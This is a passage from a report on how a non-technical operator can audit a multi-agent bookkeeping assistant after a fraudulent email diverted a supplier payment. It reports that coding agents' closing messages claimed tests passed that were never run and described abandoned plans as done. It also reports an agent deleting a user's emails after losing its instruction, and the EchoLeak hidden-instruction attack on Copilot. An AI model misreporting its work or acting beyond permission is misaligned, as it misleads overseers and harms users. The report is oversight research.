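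A replay from stored answers reproduces the run but can't show what would have happened with the right account number. To find out, the software can branch off just before the subagent read the number and re-run only the later steps with the number corrected. If the change is at step 150 of a 200-step run, the first 149 steps need no new model calls.

Compensating means taking a new action to make up for an effect that nobody can reverse exactly. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sort actions into four classes by what undoing them would take:

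| Class | What undoing takes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No change | Nothing | Reading an invoice |
| Reversible | An exact opposite | Deleting a file the agent created |
| Compensable | A new action that makes the result acceptable | Sending a correction after a wrong email |
| Irreversible | Impossible, or far too expensive | A settled payment |

Restoring 4417 in the memory graph doesn't bring back the £4,200. The bookkeeper can ask her bank to recover the money, but the bank may get back all, some or none of it. She also still owes Arden for the paper.

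Zhai and colleagues argue that changing an agent's tools can remove these burdens, but improving its model can't. They measure the share of an agent's tools whose effects either change nothing or are exactly reversible. If the invoice subagent has six tools and only the email-sending tool falls outside those two classes, its share is 5/6, or 83%. Replacing the tool that drafts payments with one that sends them lowers the share to 4/6, or 67%. The measure is crude because it gives a payment tool the same weight as one that reads a calendar. But it supports letting agents prepare payments and leaving the irreversible step to a person.

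*Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that a compensating action needs its own permissions and can fail, and that an error message doesn't prove the original action had no effect. Someone therefore has to check with the bank before the agent retries a payment. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) adds that an agent told to recover from a failure has to infer the details it needs from its context and the tool descriptions. It's safer to store the bank's reference and the cancellation method when the agent makes the draft.

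Researchers disagree about whether compensation needs fresh approval. In the *Five-Plane* design, permission for an action includes permission to compensate for it if the conditions for the action no longer hold. *Agent libOS* (2026) records how reversible each action is but never compensates automatically, and any compensation needs separate authorisation. The more permissive rule seems fine for cancelling a draft that nobody has approved, but the bookkeeper should use the stricter one for anything that moves money again.

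### When changes arrive faster than people can review them

All of this assumes that somebody reads the change records. Programmers at software companies have reviewed each other's changes for years, and recent evidence from those companies isn't encouraging.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 to double output per engineer with AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests (proposed changes that colleagues can review) from January 2024 to April 2026.

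| | Before the goal | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Total volume grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review. People reviewed more changes than before, but if the volume and review figures cover the same months, about nine times as many changes went in without human review (3.1 × 32% compared with 11%).

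He and colleagues estimated AI's effect on output by comparing the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with the change over the same months for coworkers whose use stayed the same. Their main estimate is a 46% rise in output at the level of use in April 2026. They did not randomly assign developers to use AI, and estimates of the effect of adoption vary considerably with the method. The review figures are weaker evidence of causation because they are company-wide trends with no comparison group. Human review also fell partly because the company chose to start sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval.

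Developers did not later reverse a larger share of changes, and follow-up fixes within two weeks did not increase. This is somewhat reassuring, but He and colleagues caution that such measures miss slower problems. The false bank details also caused no visible problems for more than two weeks.

The company had unlimited budgets for AI tools and is probably an extreme case. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at public code from 224 organisations and found that the review rate for changes made with AI was typically about 8 percentage points lower than for other changes. Weighting the figures by contributor removed the gap. But reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code fell by about half for both kinds of change. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that 61% of agents' pull requests in popular projects had no recorded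 review. Someone may have read them without commenting, but an auditor couldn't show that anyone had.

The bookkeeper's position is better in one respect, because her assistant takes 1,200 actions a day but adds only about 22 facts a day (2,000 in three months). At 15 seconds each, she could read the new facts in under six minutes. If 100 of the 2,000 affect payments, she has about one a day to approve. Updates and deletions would add to this, and phoning a supplier would take her longer than 15 seconds.

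She could reduce the work further by reviewing the less important changes once a week, grouped by supplier, so that five edits to one supplier's contact details appear as a single before-and-after comparison. New bank details should be reviewed separately, because in a batch she might approve them together with thirty harmless changes.

Limiting the rate of change helps when the review backlog keeps growing. If 30 changes a day need review and the operator gets through 20, 200 will be waiting after 20 working days. The software could stop accepting new changes of that kind once 40 are waiting. Agents would then have to wait for her, but without the limit she would be approving changes she hadn't read. Nakajima's software has similar limits on events, model calls and cost, which stop a runaway chain of reactions, though he calls them a blunt instrument.

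Automatic checks can handle some of the review. In L3M, a second model reviews risky requests, and the agent can defend a request or choose a safer way to do the same work. A person decides only if the two models still disagree. In tests on 37 computing tasks, they still disagreed on 2.4% of reviewed requests. The median review took 8.6 seconds, and reviews didn't noticeably change the success rate. But the tests involved no people and didn't measure whether the reviewer was right. When the reviewer objected and the agent defended its request, the reviewer withdrew its objection about nine times in ten. It may have been too cautious at first, or too easy to persuade.

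A fixed rule that holds every change to bank details until the bookkeeper has phoned the supplier is more dependable than a second model's check. The rule would have stopped change 3 on 14 March, however convincing the email was.

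## Can an operator without technical training understand the records?

A rule that holds new bank details until the bookkeeper has phoned the supplier works only if she understands what she is asked to check. She needs a version of the records that she can read in half an hour a day, and a way to see the details when something looks odd.

Software can show the same case in four layers, each linked to the next:

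1. One line per outcome, such as a payment or a sent email.
2. A short account of the case in ordinary sentences.
3. A view of what depended on what.
4. The raw record, with every field.

On the morning of 2 April, the first layer might look like this:

| Payment waiting for approval | Amount | Account |
|---|---|---|
| Arden Paper | £4,200 | **First payment to this account. Nobody has confirmed it** |
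| Hale Couriers | £96 | Same as the last 11 payments |
| Northgate Energy | £310 | Same as the last 3 payments |

If she opened the first line, she would see the second layer:

> You asked the assistant to pay this week's invoices (A1). It has drafted a payment of £4,200 to Arden Paper, to an account ending in 9032 (A4). The office's two earlier payments to Arden went to an account ending in 4417. The new account number came from an email of 14 March (B3), which the mail subagent stored that day (B4). The assistant has assumed that Arden sent the email. There is no record that anyone has phoned Arden to check.

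The third layer would trace the draft (A4) to a memory read (A3), the stored entry it returned (B4), and the email that entry came from (B3). The fourth would show A4 in full, including its time and the bank's reference. The bookkeeper would rarely open the raw record, but an expert or her bank might, and the links would take them to the payment she was asking about.

A first line that read "Arden Paper, £4,200, waiting" would be just as accurate, and the bookkeeper would probably approve it. The order of information in the upper layers therefore matters a great deal. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) showed 12 people finished web tasks and asked whether the agent's answers were right. People found the most errors with a summary built around the task's specification and the fewest with a flowchart of the agent's steps. Those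 who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. The account above includes the assistant's assumption about the email because a list of sensible-looking steps could have reassured the bookkeeper.

### Who should write the short account?

Ordinary software can describe a record by filling in a template from its fields, but only for cases somebody foresaw. A language model can describe any case, but it can leave things out or get them wrong.

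*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) measured both problems by comparing coding agents' closing messages with the logs of 5,851 sessions. On average, a message referred to 9.4% of the agent's actions. Most of the omissions are unavoidable, since a typical session had 59 actions and a message that covered them all would be as long as the log. But the amount a message left out gave almost no warning of trouble. In sessions where a developer later changed or removed the agent's code, the messages omitted only 1.6 percentage points more of the actions than in other sessions.

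Simple matching rules couldn't settle some claims, so a model judged them, and the researchers also checked 99 of these by hand. For 36% of the 99, the log contained an action that supported the claim. One agent reported that all tests had passed, but it had only searched the test files and never run them. An unsupported claim may still be true, and these were the harder cases, so the 36% doesn't measure the accuracy of closing messages in general.

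The model had accepted 67% of the same claims. It accepted 37 claims that the human reader rejected, and rejected only 7 that the human accepted. Some of this leniency could come from the model being similar to the agents, since earlier research has found that models tend to favour text like their own. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich acknowledge that other steps of their analysis used a model from the same family as most of the agents. They planned a comparison with an open model but did not run it, so the size of the effect is unknown.

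When an agent departed from its original plan, its closing message also tended to describe the plan rather than what the agent had done. If the lead agent planned to compare Arden's account number with the previous one and then skipped that step, its message might suggest it had made the comparison.

One safeguard is to link each statement to a record. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest linking a claim about an action to the tool call that performed it, and a claim about an outcome to the action that verified it. "Arden's new details are confirmed" would then need a link to the record of a phone call. If the only link led to the email of 14 March, the bookkeeper could see the problem without technical knowledge.

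A link doesn't help if the record is wrong. In an earlier study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, a participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to a shopping cart, and believed it, but the cart contained two. Links can't reveal omissions either, because a summary could have a good link for every sentence and still leave out the new account. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) presents a benchmark that tests whether monitoring programs can find consequential choices that an agent did not show its user, and can point to the evidence.

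For a small office, the simplest protection is a fixed list of facts that every report of a payment must include, such as the account number, where that number came from, whether it is new and whether anyone has confirmed it. Ordinary software should fill in these facts, and a model can write the rest. If the bookkeeper also wants a model to look for problems, that model should read the raw records instead of the agent's message, and preferably come from a different company than the agent's model. Its answers are still only leads to check, and the investigators of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face also had reservations about using a model to read the records.

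### Turning a trace into something readable

The third layer needs links between steps, which many logs lack. AgentTrails, the prototype from Wu and colleagues that turns logs into diagrams, tries to reconstruct them afterwards. If eⱼ is something that step j produced and cᵢ is a later tool call, the program draws a link when

K(eⱼ) ∩ refs(cᵢ) ≠ ∅, with j < i

Here K(eⱼ) is the set of identifying strings in the earlier output, such as a file name or reference number, and refs(cᵢ) is the set of strings that the later call contains. A link requires the two sets to share at least one string. On 2 April, the memory read returned an account number and the payment call contained the same number, so the program should link A3 to A4.

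The program then collects weaker matches, such as shared search terms, as candidates. A language model suggests corrections to the diagram, and the program rejects any that violate chronological order or refer to a step that doesn't exist. Exact matches, candidates and the model's edits stay distinct, so a reader can tell a matching account number from a guess.

AgentTrails builds each of these diagrams from a single trace. For Arden, the diagram would stop at the memory read of 2 April, and linking that read to the March email would still require an identifier that the office's software had recorded. AgentTrails can also merge similar steps from several runs into one diagram, which makes unusual branches easier to see. Wu and colleagues demonstrate it on examples from physics and genetics. They call early results on their ten hand-marked traces promising but give no figures, and they have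 not tested the diagrams with readers.

*Annotrace* (Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues, 2026) describes a program of the same name, which breaks a run into steps that a person can label. The program reads six log formats and nests the steps, so that a subagent's work appears under the request that started it. The reader chooses which questions to answer about each step. The bookkeeper might choose "Did this change where money goes?", with the answers "yes", "no" and "can't tell". A model can propose questions after reading ten runs, and can suggest answers before the reader gives her own. The program records whether each answer came from a person or a model, and never replaces a person's decision with a suggestion.

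One of their examples shows why labelling steps can be worthwhile even when the result is right. An agent had to find out whether a certain man was an actor. It concluded in its reasoning that he was a software engineer, yet it answered "yes", which happened to be correct. A single label for the whole run would have marked it as a success.

The evaluation of Annotrace is small. On 40 runs, the program divided the traces into the same 235 units that earlier researchers had marked by hand, which shows that it splits traces correctly, at least in that format. Two models labelling six runs gave the same answer to 20 of 22 questions, but this doesn't show that the labels are right, because two models can make the same mistake. Neither result shows that a person understood a run better. A reader who sees the model's answer first may also accept it without checking.

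### What happens when people use these displays?

Several teams have tested displays of this kind on people. *XAGEN* (Wang, Koh and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that draws a multi-agent run as a flowchart and uses a model to judge each result. *AgentGUI* (2026) and *From Watching to Steering* (2026) present displays for research and coding agents. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) presents a spreadsheet agent that pauses to explain each step that changes data or affects later steps. Of these studies, only *XAI for Coding Agent Failures* (Joshi, 2026) included a group described as non-technical. It tested a report that combines a diagram, an explanation and recommended fixes.

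| Study | Participants | Task | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Koh and colleagues | 8 people from the researchers' organisation, with varied experience of developing AI | Repair two badly configured workflows | Raw logs plus AgentOps, a commercial dashboard | Better ratings for understanding, usability, helpfulness and satisfaction |
| *AgentGUI* | 8 people | Answer questions about runs of an AI research agent | The agent's own dashboard | 93% correct instead of 80% |
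| *From Watching to Steering* | 20 people who had used coding agents | Answer questions about 10 coding traces | The coding tool's own display | More accurate and faster answers |
| Sabouri and colleagues | 12 graduate students and 4 finance professionals | Complete two spreadsheet tasks | The same agent without the step-by-step features | Fuller explanations of what the agent did, but similar success (53% and 50% of subtasks) |
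| Joshi | 10 developers and 10 people in product management, design and annotation | Find out why a coding agent failed | The raw trace, alone or with a chatbot's explanation | Non-technical group: 76% accuracy, compared with 18% and 52% |

Wang, Koh and colleagues measured only opinions, but say they plan to add objective measures such as the time taken to find an error. Their participants also had to edit configuration files, which the bookkeeper would never do. Wang, Koh and colleagues group AGDebugger, which Epperson, Bansal and colleagues presented in 2025, with tools that let users change agents' behaviour during a run and see the agents' messages as diagrams. These tools are useful to someone who knows how the agents should behave, and most are designed for developers.

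Joshi's result is the most encouraging for the bookkeeper. Non-technical participants took 12.8 minutes with the raw trace and rarely found the cause. With the structured report, they took 4.2 minutes and did better (76%) than developers who had a chatbot's explanation (68%).

But there are several reasons for caution. Joshi worked alone, and some of the paper's figures conflict. The paper counts 1 of 32 failures as a planning failure in one place and 43.8% of them in another. Each participant saw one failure per condition, so scoring ten people as right or wrong would give multiples of 10%. The scores of 18%, 52% and 76% imply partial credit, which the paper doesn't explain. The report that participants read also includes a root-cause analysis, so the test may largely have measured whether they could copy the answer. The program that classified the failures was wrong in 6 of 32 cases, and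 the paper doesn't report how participants did when the report they read was wrong.

Joshi's ten non-technical participants and Sabouri and colleagues' four finance professionals are the most similar to the bookkeeper, though Joshi's participants worked alongside software teams and everyone in Sabouri and colleagues' study had used Excel. Joshi's participants also knew that the agent had failed, whereas nobody told the bookkeeper between 14 March and 9 April that there was anything to find. These studies don't show whether someone like her would notice an error during an ordinary week or still be reading the display after six months.

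### Feeling informed

In their final study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues gave 12 participants a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster, by 0.65 standard deviations, but their accuracy barely improved (0.18). When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right (0.85). These estimates are rough because the study was so small, but a clearer display could make the bookkeeper more confident in approving a wrong payment.

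People's preferences are a poor guide to what helps them. XAGEN's participants liked the flowchart best of its three main features, and 18 of Joshi's 20 participants praised the diagrams. But when Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared three summaries, the flowchart was the least effective. The studies used different diagrams, so another flowchart might have done better, but testing that would require counting the errors people find with it.

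Sabouri and colleagues used a better measure than ratings. They asked participants to explain aloud what the agent had done and why, then counted the steps, reasons, formulas, mistakes and specific cells each participant mentioned. Participants mentioned an average of 4.38 of these details with the step-by-step agent and 2.94 without it. A long explanation can still be wrong, and one participant said they checked less thoroughly because they trusted the step-by-step agent more.

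An office can test understanding directly with questions whose answers are in the records. For the Arden payment, they might be:

| What she has to do | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Which account did the assistant choose? | The one ending in 9032 |
| Explain | Why not the account it used before? | An email of 14 March replaced the number on file |
| Predict | If another supplier emails new bank details tomorrow, which account will the next draft use? | The one in the email, unless somebody has added a check |

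The bookkeeper should say how sure she is before she sees the answers. If she is very sure and wrong, the display is misleading her. None of the results above came from asking people to predict what an agent would do next, which the bookkeeper has to do whenever she gives the assistant a new permission.

### Which records should she read?

Even with good displays, the bookkeeper can read only about 120 of the day's 1,200 records. If she picks a random share q of them, and k of the day's records are bad, her chance of seeing at least one bad record is

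1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

If the operator reads a random tenth of the records (q = 0.1), she has a 10% chance of seeing a single bad record. If there are five bad records, her chance of seeing at least one is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. To raise that to 95%, she would have to read about 45% of the records, which would take two and a quarter hours. She also has to recognise the problem when she sees it. If she does so half the time, reading a random tenth gives her a 5% chance of catching a single bad record and a 23% chance of catching at least one of five.

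The operator could read the record of every action that affects anything outside the office, instead of a random tenth of the records. If the assistant drafts 12 payments and sends a total of 48 emails and orders a day, reading those 60 records takes 15 minutes, which leaves 15 minutes for a random sample of the rest.

| What she reads in half an hour | Chance of seeing the Arden draft | Chance of seeing the memory entry of 14 March |
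|---|---|---|
| A random tenth | 10% | 10% |
| Every action with an outside effect, plus a random sample | 100% | About 5% |
| The same, plus every change to a fact that directs money | 100% | 100% |

The last row adds only about one record a day, so reviewing it is by far the best use of her time. The random sample is still worth keeping because it can reveal sorting mistakes, such as a tool that sends messages but is classed as read-only. It is also fairly good at finding recurring faults. If the same fault happens once a day and she samples 5% of the remaining records, she has a 64% chance of seeing it at least once in 20 working days.

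### How carefully do people read approval requests?

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its permission requests. A careful person would also approve 97% if that share of requests were harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness.

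Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is stronger evidence. Once in each session, the request on the screen showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. The testers worked in a practice environment where they had little to lose, and Anthropic published the results to support replacing most approvals with an automatic check. Even so, the 5% rate suggests that a long series of requests offers very little protection.

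Experienced users choose to receive fewer approval requests. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on an earlier Anthropic study in which new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. After about 750 sessions, users did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at about 9% of steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this to mean that they stop approving each step and instead intervene when something goes wrong. That can work for file edits, which are reversible, but it would not have worked for Arden, because nothing looked wrong until a week after the payment.

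Fatigue comes from the number of requests, but automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine produces because it is usually right, can affect someone who sees only one request a day. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a study of agent use in a computational biology laboratory, argues that very reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones because people grow complacent. Passi and Singh call oversight "nominal" when a person has an approval button but not the information or control to use it well, and warn that such a person may be blamed for failures that others caused. The bookkeeper would be in that position if her approval screen had shown only Arden's name and the amount.

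Earlier experiments cited by Sabouri and colleagues suggest a partial remedy. People relied less on wrong AI advice when the software made them think before accepting it, but they preferred the less demanding versions, even though they did worse with them. Sabouri and colleagues also cite research that found people rely on AI too much when checking it takes more effort than it seems to be worth.

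The approval screen could therefore require the bookkeeper to type the last four digits of Arden's account from an older invoice. She would type 4417, and the software would show her that the draft uses 9032. Doing this for every payment would soon annoy her, so the software should require it only for changes that need approval first. She would get 13 requests a day, for 12 payments and one changed fact, which is far fewer than the 50 at which Anthropic's testers had almost stopped refusing. But the testers got their requests in one session, and nobody knows how attention holds up at 13 a day over several months.

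### When every step has approval but the outcome doesn't

Even careful approvals can miss harm if they cover individual operations rather than the whole task. In the student essay *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, Huang (2026) argues that people state what they want as a task, but software asks for permission one operation at a time. In Huang's account, harm comes from the combined effect of the operations, which an approval record with "forty-seven green lights" doesn't show.

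In the Arden case, each permission and approval the bookkeeper gave was reasonable, but she had never agreed to let an unknown sender choose where Arden's money went.

People can approve plans instead of single operations, but this doesn't ensure that they catch mistakes or that the agent does what they approved. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of single requests. They may read plans more carefully, or plans may need changing more often. Agents may also not follow an approved plan. In Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's sessions, they abandoned an average of 27.7% of their planned steps. Even a plan that looks fine can be wrong. The bookkeeper would probably have approved "Pay the three invoices due this week, using the bank details on file", and the assistant could have followed that plan exactly and paid the fraudster.

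An operator can also approve the intended outcome. Huang points to software projects in which users approve a description of the desired end state before the agent writes any code. The bookkeeper might approve this description: "Each supplier receives the amount on its invoice, in an account that the office has used before or confirmed by phone." The Arden draft doesn't meet that condition, no matter how many of its steps were approved.

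The software has to store the condition outside the conversation and check it before each payment. Huang describes a researcher who told an agent to suggest which emails to delete and wait for her permission. The agent lost the instruction from its memory and began deleting her messages.

Somebody also has to think of the right condition, and some outcomes can't be checked in advance. Huang cites a proposal from Google DeepMind that nobody should hand over a task unless software can verify its outcome. Applied strictly, that rule would stop the assistant from preparing payments, since only Arden can confirm that it has its money. The office can instead let software check the account before payment and leave the bookkeeper to check Arden's next statement. The record of her approval (A7) should then list the conditions the software had checked and those nobody could check yet.

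## How can an operator test whether the system is still auditable?

An operator can choose a past action at random and try to explain it from the records alone, within a time limit. The bookkeeper could do this in half an hour a month:

1. Choose the action. She numbers last month's payments, orders and sent emails, using the bank statement and other outside records, and lets a random-number program pick one. If she chose from the log, she could never pick an action that the log had missed.
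2. Start a timer. She may use the log, the memory graph and the change records. She may not ask the assistant or rely on her own memory.
3. Answer five questions, giving the record that supports each answer. What happened? On what information? Under which rule? Through whom? Is the evidence sound?
4. Stop after 30 minutes. Any answer without a supporting record counts as missing, including "probably from an invoice".

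If she remembers the case too well, her accountant can do the exercise for her.

Explaining one randomly chosen action is weak evidence that the system is auditable. If the bookkeeper can't explain 10% of the assistant's actions, checking one at random will miss the problem nine times out of ten, and she would need to check 29 for a 95% chance of finding it. She should therefore also deliberately check an action where failing to explain it would be serious, such as the first payment to a new account.

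### A complete audit of the Arden payment

Eight steps matter for the Arden payment. Suppose the log contains seven of them, and the stored account number lacks its source:

| Step | Record | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Mail subagent reads the email | B3 | Complete |
| Mail subagent stores the account number | B4 | Source missing |
| Lead agent briefs the invoice subagent | A2 | Complete |
| Invoice subagent reads the stored number | A3 | Complete |
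| Invoice subagent checks the invoice | None | Missing |
| Invoice subagent drafts the payment | A4 | Complete |
| Bookkeeper approves the draft | A7 | Complete |
| Bank pays | A8 | Complete |

The bookkeeper starts at the payment and works backwards. This is what she can establish, compared with what she could establish if B4 included its source:

| Question | With this log | With the source in B4 |
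|---|---|---|
| What happened? | The bank paid £4,200 to an account ending in 9032 | The same |
| On what information? | A number that the mail subagent stored on 14 March, origin unknown | An email of 14 March that nobody had confirmed |
| Under which rule? | She approved the payment, as the office requires. Nobody can tell whether the number came from an unverified message | The payment broke the rule against using details from unverified messages |
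| Through whom? | The lead agent and invoice subagent, with a number from the mail subagent | The same, plus the sender of the email |
| Is the evidence sound? | The log's fingerprints match those her accountant received on 14 March and 2 April | The same |

She might still find the email. Suppose the mail subagent read 30 emails that morning, and the log contains their identifiers but not their text. She could search the mailbox for "9032" and would probably find the false message, unless someone had deleted it. Finding it would be reason enough to phone Arden, but it wouldn't prove that the subagent took the number from that email, because a forged invoice could contain the same number.

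The log also leaves open whether the invoice subagent skipped its invoice check or the software failed to record it.

### Why the scores look better than the audit

The log has seven of the eight relevant steps, so Nian and colleagues' action coverage rate is

7/8 = 0.875

Record fidelity averages the share of necessary fields over the seven recorded steps. If each step needs five fields and only B4 lacks one, it is

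(6 × 5/5 + 4/5) / 7 = 0.971

Attribution completeness is the share of relevant actions for which an auditor can recover the whole chain back to the person who made the request. Seven of the eight actions were recorded, each with a complete chain, so attribution completeness is also 7/8.

To calculate the share of decidable rules, suppose the office has these five:

| Rule | Outcome |
|---|---|
| The bookkeeper approves every payment | Comply |
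| Only the invoice subagent drafts payments | Comply |
| Payments over £5,000 need a second approval | Comply |
| No payment to bank details taken from an unverified message | Undecidable |
| The invoice subagent checks each invoice before drafting a payment | Undecidable |

The share is 3/5, or 0.6.

A coverage rate of 87.5% doesn't show whether the bookkeeper can answer her main question, where the account number came from, because the rate gives every step the same weight. A log with only four of the eight steps (reading the email, storing the number, retrieving it and drafting the payment) would score 50%, but she could use it to find the number's source if each record linked to the one before.

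Record fidelity may not reflect the missing source, because it counts only the fields needed to reconstruct an action's outward effect. B4's effect was to put 9032 on file, and the log shows this even though the source is missing, so on a strict reading fidelity is 100%.

Attribution completeness has a different weakness. The chain for the stored number ends with the bookkeeper, because she asked the assistant to sort the mail, and leaves out the fraudster who supplied the number. Nian and colleagues' broader version, which recovers a network of influences, would need the missing link between the email and the stored fact to include the fraudster.

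The share of decidable rules reveals the problem only because the office had written down a rule about unverified messages. Without that rule, the share would rise from 60% to 75%, even though the log would be no better. With the rule kept, adding the source to B4 would raise the share from 60% to 80% and answer the main question.

The coverage rate also depends on who lists the relevant actions. The eight steps in this example are known, but in a real audit someone has to work out which steps should have happened, because a list copied from the log would always give 100% coverage.

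Nian and colleagues' definition requires a minimum for each of these measures, but they leave the values to whoever deploys the system and acknowledge that they offer no tested guidance on choosing them. Nobody else appears to have validated thresholds either. The operator should probably require an answer to all five questions every time for payments and changes to bank details, but she can accept more gaps when the assistant handles calendar entries.

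### The Auditability Card

Nian and colleagues also propose an Auditability Card, a one-page form with six questions for anyone who builds or supplies an agent system. They filled in part of one for Aegis, the program that checks tool calls before they run. The last column shows how the bookkeeper's assistant might compare:

| What the card covers | Aegis | The bookkeeper's assistant |
|---|---|---|
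| Which actions the system records | Tool calls, with arguments, output, time and decision | Tool calls, handovers and memory changes, but not invoice checks |
| Which stages of a task it covers | Allowed, blocked, waiting and approved calls, but not delegation | Delegation, drafting, approval and payment |
| Which rules software can check | Structural rules that the operator sets | Three of the office's five |
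| Which chain of responsibility is available | The immediate caller and session, with earlier callers only partly covered | The chain back to each request, but not the source of every stored fact |
| What protects the record | Signatures and a hash chain | A hash chain, with fingerprints sent to the accountant |
| What happens if logs are missing | No built-in recovery | She relies on the mailbox and the bank statement |

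The card is most useful before the bookkeeper buys or connects something, because a vague or empty answer is easy to spot. But suppliers fill it in themselves, so she should check their answers with the exercise. The card also doesn't cover whether the operator can understand the records. She could add a line for how long her last exercise took and which questions she couldn't answer.

### What to keep for an investigation

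Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, offer a more detailed list of what developers and deployers should retain. (A deployer is a person or organisation that uses an AI system in its work.) They divide it into three groups:

| What to retain | Examples | In the Arden case |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Every input and output of the model and the software around it, written reasoning, times and identifiers | The email, the brief, the memory read and the draft |
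| System documents | Model and software versions, settings, and a log of changes to them | Version 7 of the invoice subagent's instructions |
| Tool information | The tool's version, how the agent got access, errors, and the tool's state before, during and after use | The payment server's permissions and the bank's approval queue |

Ezell and colleagues use EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, to show why this matters. Researchers showed that an email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential information without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the weakness, but Ezell and colleagues point out that the public accounts don't show whether Copilot mistook the hidden instructions for the user's or recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway. To find out, investigators would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the model's reasoning and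 the record of Microsoft's changes.

Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for a default period and extending that period if someone needs to investigate. They suggest longer periods where incidents are more likely or more serious, such as when an agent helps with financial decisions or can make purchases.

The bookkeeper shouldn't rely on the model provider's copy. According to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default in 2025. Under that policy, the provider's copy of the 14 March work would have expired on 13 April, four days after the real Arden Paper asked for its money.

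### A rule for adding parts

To decide how far to expand the assistant, the bookkeeper should repeat the same exercise before and after adding any tool server, subagent or memory function. She should keep the new part only if she can still explain an action that used it.

Running the exercise before an addition shows whether the existing system passes. If it doesn't, she should fix it first, because the addition will give her more to explain. She should also add one part at a time. If she connects three servers in a week and then can't trace a payment, she won't know which one caused the problem.

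For the exercise after an addition, she chooses among actions that involved the new part, preferably ones in which it exchanged information with an older part. A week's use may be enough for a tool server, but a memory function needs longer, since the false account number affected nothing for nineteen days. She should also record how long each exercise takes. If the time rises from 8 minutes to 25, the assistant still passes, but the next addition may well push the time over the limit.

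By spring, the assistant had gained six tool servers, four subagents and a memory graph. If the exercise after each addition also serves as the one before the next, these 11 additions require 12 exercises, or six hours over about three months.

If an exercise fails and better records can't solve the problem, she can limit what the new part does, merge it with another or remove it. Suppose she can't trace the facts that the mail subagent stores, but its updates to supplier records save her 24 hours a year. Instead of removing that ability, she could let it update delivery days and contact names but require a source and a phone call for bank details. If 12 suppliers a year change banks and each call takes 10 minutes, she spends 2 hours a year on calls, so she keeps most of the time saved and closes the route that the fraudster used.

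Merging two subagents removes a handover where information can be lost. But merging the mail and invoice subagents would be a mistake, because one agent would then both read strangers' emails and draft payments. Removing a part makes most sense when another part does the same job with better records. If the assistant can draft payments through the payments server, it doesn't also need a tool that clicks through the bank's website.

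A subagent that summarises meetings may be very useful even if nobody can trace each sentence, and that failure is acceptable if the subagent can't write to memory, send messages or affect payments. The rule's burden depends on how strictly the operator applies it. The rule follows from how new parts interact with old ones, but nobody appears to have tested it in a real office. Showing that it prevents losses would require following offices that use it.

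### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for logs and human oversight, but the ones relevant here apply only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. They apply to both providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system in its work.

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
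|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | The system can automatically record events throughout its lifetime |
| 14 | Provider | People can effectively oversee the system while it is in use |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the automatic logs under its control |
| 26 | Deployer | Follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs |

According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, the logs required by Article 12 of the EU AI Act must cover events that help identify risks or substantial changes and monitor the system in use. The European Commission's *Article 26* states that deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. *EU AI Act Article 12 evidence pack*, a guide in the Bernstein software's documentation, gives the same minimum for Article 19. The people who oversee the system need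 suitable training and the authority to act.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed these duties. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in regulated products under Annex I. The original start date for the Annex III uses was 2 August 2026.

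Many small office systems will fall outside these duties. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the areas in Annex III, and medical devices and machinery among the products in Annex I. Preparing payments to paper suppliers fits none of these categories. A system in a listed area may also avoid the high-risk class, under certain conditions, if it poses no significant risk to people's health, safety or rights. The Council of the European Union (2026) notes that a provider relying on this exception must still document its assessment. The Commission's guidelines on the classification were still a draft in July 2026, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

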